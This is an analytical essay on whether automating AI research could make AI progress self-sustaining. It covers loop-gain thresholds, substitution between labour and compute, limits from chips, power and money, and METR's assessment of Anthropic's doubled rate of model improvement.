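Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a closely related threshold. In this model, the loop amplifies improvements if AI's contribution to later research, after losses along the way, exceeds the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev supposes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that research gets harder as AI nears it. In one version, the difficulty is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the limit already covered. If AI's contribution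 stays at 3, the ratio of contribution to difficulty starts at 1.5 and falls below one once AI has covered a third of the distance. After that, each improvement would still lead to another, but a smaller one. A new approach to AI could move the limit further away and restart the process.

Burtsev also points out that fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. More money and compute can speed up research without changing the ratio, and a loop just above the threshold may accelerate too slowly to notice at first. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, but this finding alone is not enough to conclude that the loop gain exceeds one.

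A model calibrated to one company's productivity could underestimate how strongly AI improvements lead to further improvements if it ignores what the company learns from competitors. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, which learns from published papers and former employees. Improvements would die out at either company in isolation, but across both companies each one leads to 1.1 more, so their number grows with each round.

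### The data that would decide it

The growth rate of efficiency is the most valuable missing number, because changing it from threefold to tenfold a year would reverse the result of the September calibration. To estimate it, outsiders need to know how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024, which is mostly secret. Tadepalli's version requires the amount of compute needed to run leading models at a fixed level of performance, which researchers currently have to infer from the prices of models that anyone can download.

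Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would show how fast total research effort is growing and whether the gap is closer to the factor of 1.8 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration or to Naam's 5 to 10.

A company could measure directly how much a more capable model adds to research, which budgets can't show, by randomly assigning older and newer models to its research teams and comparing how much the teams achieve. Two models one ECI point apart would be too similar for a useful test. With models five points apart, the newer one would have to make research about 2.2 times as productive to meet the 15 per cent threshold, whereas a rise of 9 per cent per point would make research about 1.5 times as productive. The projects would have to run long enough to include waiting for experiments, or the test would only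 measure how fast people write code.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also favours experiments, because experts disagree widely about what the existing data mean. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amounts of labour and experimental compute that teams receive, to find out how well one can replace the other. Such experiments would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

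Measuring AI's contribution separately for each kind of algorithm would also help. If AI mostly helps to run finished models more efficiently, a loop gain above one would probably produce only a temporary burst of growth. The gain would be much more likely to last if AI also helped to design new model architectures.

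## Whether compute, data and money would run short

A return to research above one helps little if AI researchers lack the chips to run their experiments. Copying an AI researcher costs little, but testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips. If a laboratory went from a thousand researchers to a million without buying more chips, most of the new researchers' ideas might have to wait to be tested.

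### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same amount of research for the least money will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two are easy to swap if σ is large, but if it is near zero, the company will keep using them in nearly the same proportions whatever they cost.

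If σ is infinite, labour and compute are perfect substitutes. For example, a day of careful thought might always save a laboratory ten experiments, no matter how many it has already saved. A laboratory with unlimited AI labour could then stop running experiments altogether. If σ is zero, neither can replace the other. If each improvement takes exactly one week of a researcher's time and 10,000 chip-hours, for instance, a laboratory with a million chip-hours a week finds 100 improvements a week whether it has 100 researchers or 100 million, so adding AI labour doesn't help once all the chips are in use.

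For the cases in between, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula. If compute K and labour L both start at 1 and each takes half the research budget, research effort F is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

or √(KL) when σ is 1. The table keeps compute at 1 and shows how far research effort rises as AI multiplies the labour.

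| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 270 |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 51 | 500 |

When σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and the software loop can run away only if β in Jones's equation is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have set off an explosion without any AI. If σ is exactly one, r is multiplied by labour's share of the research budget, so an r of 1.5 with a share of one half becomes 0.75. The familiar condition, r > 1, applies unchanged only when σ exceeds one.

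The ceiling may be high, though. With σ at 0.9 and the same equal shares, it is about 500 times the original effort, and multiplying labour by a thousand raises effort more than 16-fold. A σ just below one would therefore rule out endless acceleration but still allow a large speed-up.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies behaved as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour combines with raw compute, as in the formula. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the cost of labour relative to compute, so σ is about 2.6 and a shortage of chips need not stop the loop.

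Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, because a trick that helps a small model may fail in a large one. If the leading model takes ten times as much compute to train as its predecessor, a useful experiment also takes ten times as much, and a company whose research compute has grown tenfold can run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the leading model in the same proportion.

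Seen this way, experiments have become more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as people do with something they can't replace. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing by itself.

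Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of experiments in the second model, and they warn that this model's result in particular could be badly wrong. The first result depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, although they call the results qualitatively similar.

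Later work by one of the same researchers suggests that a third is much too low. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest of the spending, which at OpenAI was about nine times the cost of the final runs, paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

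If the true ratio had been nine in every year, σ would be the same, because the calculation uses only changes. But nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant over a decade in which the companies changed greatly. The 2024 figure is also approximate. Epoch AI derived it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a forecast. The figure also measures dollars, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

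These shares also don't show whether AI research needs this much compute. A company might run so many experiments because there is no other way to get the answers, or because chip time has cost less than hiring the few people who could have worked them out in advance.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that gives different teams random amounts of labour and compute. It could distinguish between the two models if it also varied the size of the AI model that the teams were trying to improve. Suppose every team gets the same chips, half the teams get ten times as much AI labour, and the target is either a small model or one that takes a hundred times as much compute to train. If raw compute is what matters, the extra labour should help about equally with both targets. If experiments have to grow with the model, the extra labour should help with the small target but do almost nothing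 for the large one, because those teams will have run out of useful experiments.

Whether compute runs short depends heavily on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. If they can do it from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but if AI learned to predict from runs a ten-thousandth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases and might find better ways to do it. They also acknowledge that small runs may become less informative as the leading models grow.

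### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of chips could also slow progress in algorithms. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains came from. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings. Even with other studies' estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold.

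Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 suggests that switching to even an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The other important change was a correction to how companies divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. This also helped more at larger scales, and cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

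So the apparent steady flow of discoveries may largely be one discovery whose benefit grew each year because companies kept buying chips. The measured rate of progress then depends on which model is used as the baseline. For example, in a series of transformers that grow in size each year and all use a further improvement called mixture of experts, efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so against that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

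If compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. New ones would also be harder to find, since a method that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test. This could be serious for the software loop, which has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote estimates from this research that progress is 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. If research effort triples every year and progress on fixed chips is as slow as progress at small scale, r is only ln(1.5)/ln(3), or 0.37.

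However, the evidence for this comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The factor of 350 comes from extending a trend line far beyond the experiments, so a slightly different slope would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in data or anything after 2023. They also concede that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and that similar effort might have made the LSTM perform better.

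In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale but question whether it must stall without more chips. They illustrate how it could stall with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 200 or 2,000, does not increase capability without more chips.

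But companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed supply of chips, although university laboratories do so to some extent. An AI that had to improve itself without more chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which gives this reply some support. That is about 2.5-fold a year for seven years, towards a fixed target that is now very small. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the fall. AI agents have been less impressive at this kind of work so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their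 progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly, with each further 1 per cent costing roughly $2,500.

### Whether AI can make its own data

Better data can look like a better algorithm, because both let a company reach the same result with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 argument that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. That seems too strong for the initial training of language models up to 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the makers of a newer one claim a tenfold gain. Both figures are far below the estimated gain from the transformer. But Millidge's argument also covers the exercises companies use in later training, which have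 become much more important since 2023.

Filtering bad text out of a collection seems to be a one-time gain, since the same text can't be removed twice, but new exercises can keep adding data for as long as someone makes them. If people have to make the exercises, the supply of skilled people limits the loop, whereas if AI can make them, the loop produces this data itself.

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text, the older kind of training data, is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study arguing that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text would matter less each year.

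When a computer can check the answers to an exercise, a model can learn from its own successful attempts without human examples. This works better in mathematics, programming and AI research than in biology, where checks may be slow and inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues say people are only beginning to learn how to build good exercises, and that AI could help design them. The AI would have to write problems that its successor can't yet solve reliably, with checks that the successor can't fool.

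A model that learns from its own attempts needs a lot of compute because it has to make a great many of them. Denain and Wu count generating artificial data as part of research compute. Where AI can make its own exercises, a shortage of data therefore partly becomes a shortage of chips.

### Chips, power and local opposition

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. The computing power of the new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Epoch AI found that shortages of fast memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors, limited production in 2025, rather than a shortage of the processors themselves.

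The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If AI labour is a good substitute for compute, this growth greatly helps a company that wants to automate its research. If the two are complements, labour will matter less than compute because it is growing faster.

A single data centre can now draw as much power as a large power station produces. As of November 2026, the largest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The second-largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, could draw about 946. The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts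 in 2028.

By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In roughly a year and a half, Fairwater will have only about 2.2 times the electrical power of today's largest site. For the record to keep doubling every seven months, chips would have to become much more efficient by then, or someone would have to build a larger site that is not yet on the list.

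Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition in the United States led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in a single year, and companies can sometimes build elsewhere, so for now opposition delays construction more than it limits it. Opposition could become a limit if it spreads from towns to states.

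### The limit of what the economy can pay

Money may run short before power does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a tentative May estimate of close to $1 trillion a year for the world's capital spending on AI, which is almost 1 per cent of world output, or 3 per cent of US output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow, bring in new investors or draw on their savings.

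OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, this can't last, because chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and if the whole industry's computing power grew fourfold a year, its spending would have to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $32 trillion in 2032, which is about the present output of the United States. The economist Basil Halperin describes the general problem as running out of GDP.

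Slower growth in spending would not stop progress at once. Suppose a company tripled its stock of chips last year, from 1 unit to 3, and now spends the same amount every year on chips that become 30 per cent more cost-effective annually. Ignoring chips that wear out, its stock rises to 5.6 units, then 9.0, then 13.4. Growth falls from threefold a year to 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold, but researchers still have a larger stock to use each year. If many algorithms help only at greater scale, however, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, and a forecast that treats it as independent of compute growth would miss this second slowdown.

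The argument has one large exception, which Epoch AI acknowledges. Spending could keep doubling if AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The discussion so far has treated compute as coming from outside the loop. But better AI earns more money, which buys chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers, and those chips help produce better AI. The money may also pay for more data. This loop works directly against the bottleneck because earnings can buy the compute that the software loop lacks.

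Revenue and spending on compute are already growing quickly within single companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Loops that share several inputs need a more general test than a single loop gain. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. The test uses a matrix, a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. The following example is invented and has two inputs.

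| | If algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher | If compute is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve faster by | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| The company adds chips faster by | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Neither algorithmic efficiency nor compute can sustain its own acceleration alone. If efficiency is 1 per cent higher and compute is fixed, algorithms improve only 0.7 per cent faster, so their percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of compute when efficiency is fixed. But if efficiency is 2 per cent higher and compute is 1 per cent higher, algorithms improve faster by 2 × 0.7 + 0.8, or 2.2 per cent, and the company adds chips faster by 2 × 0.2 + 0.7, or 1.1 per cent. Each speed rises by 1.1 times as much as the corresponding input, so both percentage growth rates go up.

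That multiplier, 1.1, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. It comes from the mix of inputs, here two parts efficiency to one part compute, for which every speed rises by the same multiple of its own input. Growth accelerates if that multiple exceeds one, which happens in this example only because better algorithms earn money for chips. If the table's value for that link were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.98 and growth would slowly fade. Without the link, the eigenvalue would be 0.7.

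Cunningham and colleagues split the condition for AI into three parts that have to add up to more than one: the software loop, the training compute and data that AI earnings pay for, and the research compute that those earnings pay for. Their September calibration put the software loop at 0.56, so the other two parts would have to supply more than 0.44.

A rough calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how easily one company might do that. In their model, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each extra point also raised the company's chip budget by 7 per cent, training compute alone would contribute 6.5 × 0.07, or about 0.45. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter. If better models caused all of that growth, the figure of 7 per cent per point would hold even if the models had gained 17 points in those three months,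 which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Better models can't have been the whole cause, since some customers would have signed up for the existing ones anyway. AI companies also get most of their money from investors, who may stop investing. The more basic problem is that one company can grow by buying chips that others would have used, but the industry as a whole can't. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than world production. By May 2026, the price of renting chips had already risen by about 30 per cent that year.

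The loop is still very weak for the world as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine tenths reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Even if one point on the index raised world output by 0.8 per cent, the same calculation would give a contribution of about 0.05. A company's earnings loop could therefore stay well above one for several years while the world's loop stayed far below one.

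The loop through earnings is also slower than the software loop, because a developer has to collect revenue from a better model, and then someone has to make the chips and build data centers to run them. Most of the largest sites now under construction will not be complete until 2028. A developer can use the money a model earns this winter to rent existing chips within weeks, if another company is willing to give them up, but that money can't add much to the world's supply of chips until several newer models have replaced the one that earned it.

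## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most estimates of the loop's strength come from outsiders, who have to guess at what the companies keep secret. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR see some of this information. For eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published the findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

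METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Members of METR's team disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

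In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the private version of the same document that the speedup had plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public version was more cautious, although a company about to sell shares to the public might want to look as if it is speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

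The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic first said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the latest filing says it has. By that point Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. The threshold is separate from a loop gain of one, which METR didn't estimate.

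### The bend in the scores

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If each point on the index represents the same multiplication of effective compute, doubling the rate at which scores rise squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute. For example, a company whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would now see it grow a hundredfold.

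The estimate depends on which models it includes, and three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October, raise it. Anthropic had calculated 1.7 without the newest of the three. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's models may have scored lower than they deserved in earlier years, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

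A single model also has a large effect on the slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored almost six points above the company's old trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above it, which is within the error. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez recounts, points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and got a slope 1.63 times the old one, while a jump with no change in slope fits the data badly.

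METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which seems to conflict with Ord's explanation. They could both be right if Anthropic's total compute grew steadily but one model got an unusually large share of it, since scores would then jump with that model.

Another explanation involves reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so perhaps Anthropic only got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Each company has sped up once, and the two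 increases have not compounded to make the best available models improve four times as fast as before 2024.

This is the most damaging objection because it explains both why the bend exists and how large it is. It doesn't explain why METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing since then. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced of it.

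### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the bend began. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that they can't explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being a cause, since the bend came around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that people were finding very promising directions entirely because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

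If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If algorithms already accounted for two thirds of progress, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

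Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast by adding only labour would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times as much.

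Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but the same reasoning gives a different number if the weight given to labour changes. With a weight of two thirds instead of a half, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about five times as much labour. With a weight of one third, it takes 27 times as much. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

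Similar doubts apply to the fourfold gain from March 2026, which 130 members of Anthropic's research teams reported in a poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, read literally, the figure implies Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay considers a gain of that kind very unlikely. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

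Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, in a July note for METR (2026), still argues that an eightfold rise implies that coding agents at least doubled what individual researchers achieve. If extra code is very useful, a modest drop in the effort of writing it would have been enough to make people produce eight times as much. If extra code is of little use without other work, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, which left researchers far more time for everything else. Kwa's argument relies on a standard economic model of how people divide their time, and assumes they write code only as long as it is worth the effort.

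### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's other measurements suggest which parts of research AI has sped up most. The company tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so this kind of research should be the easiest for AI.

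In a harder trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, then scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed. Two people closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using a total of 800 hours and $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

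To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong direction. It gave Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had made a mistake. The rise over five months is more informative, though the judge might have similar preferences to the models it assessed because they belong to the same family.

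According to Anthropic figures that Rodriguez cites, Claude was doing about a quarter of its research work end to end by August, up from almost none earlier in the year, though people still supervised it. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

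People chose the problem in each of Anthropic's three tests. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose the goals itself.

Full RSI requires AI to choose the direction of research too. Anthropic argues that this ability may matter less than people think, because brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, research could go much faster even if people still chose the direction. By Amdahl's law, though, the time they need to choose would limit the speed-up.

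### Why a doubled pace can fade, hold or grow

A doubled pace of progress does not show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Suppose staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing as before, and AI now feeds back into research with a loop gain of 0.5. Each improvement from outside inputs then leads to further improvements half, a quarter, an eighth as large and so on, which add up to the size of the original. Progress therefore settles at twice its old pace.

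The same calculation, which METR did not make, gives a loop gain of 0.23 if the pace is 1.3 times the old one and 0.67 if it is three times. Both are below one, so METR's whole range is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. The September estimate of 0.56 by Cunningham and colleagues would lead to a pace about 2.3 times the old one, not far from what METR found two months later. But a loop with a gain above one would also reach a doubled pace before getting even faster.

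Under the growth equation, the possibilities look similar at first. If λ and β are both 1 and research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. If AI then suddenly doubles total research effort but its help never grows after that, the pace of progress doubles at once but soon falls back, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. To hold the doubled pace, total effort has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so AI's multiplier has to triple every year, from 2 to 6 to 18. In the table's last row, AI's help grows even faster, and the pace rises by a quarter every six months.

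| After AI doubles research effort | Pace after a year, compared with the old pace | Progress after 6 months, in years at the old pace | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays fixed | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| AI's help triples every year | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| AI's help grows faster still | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

After six months, the three cases differ by less than four months of ordinary progress. After a year, they differ by about twelve months, but METR's confidence interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is wide enough to include all three. Adding training compute, which the example leaves out, would make the cases even harder to tell apart.

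Holding the doubled pace is not self-sustaining acceleration either, because the outside inputs are still growing in every row. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but compute kept growing, so METR's data can't show directly what would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

Part of the recent growth in AI's help must also be temporary. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. If that share had started at 0.1 per cent, it would now be 10 per cent and could rise at most tenfold more. A company gets a real boost from moving chips from experiments to AI agents, but it will eventually run out of chips to move. Further gains would then require better models, more efficient ones or more chips.

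### What later measurements could settle

The simplest test is to wait for more models. If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate and stay about the same number of points above the old trend line. If the slope has doubled, that gap should grow by about the same amount each year. If progress is still accelerating, the gap should grow by a larger amount each year. Comparing models of the same size, such as successive versions of Opus, would reduce the effect of an unusually large training run.

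Epoch AI warns that more frequent model releases can look like faster progress even when progress has not sped up, and it compares eight curves, starting with a straight line, to see which fits best. Adding companies' figures together can also make growth appear to accelerate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, which did not require either company's growth rate to change.

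Results from other companies could help identify the cause. If coding agents produced the bend at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should see one too as their own agents reach similar ability. OpenAI would then speed up a second time, which nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't predict. If OpenAI doesn't speed up again despite using far more AI in its research, it will seem more likely that Anthropic was catching up.

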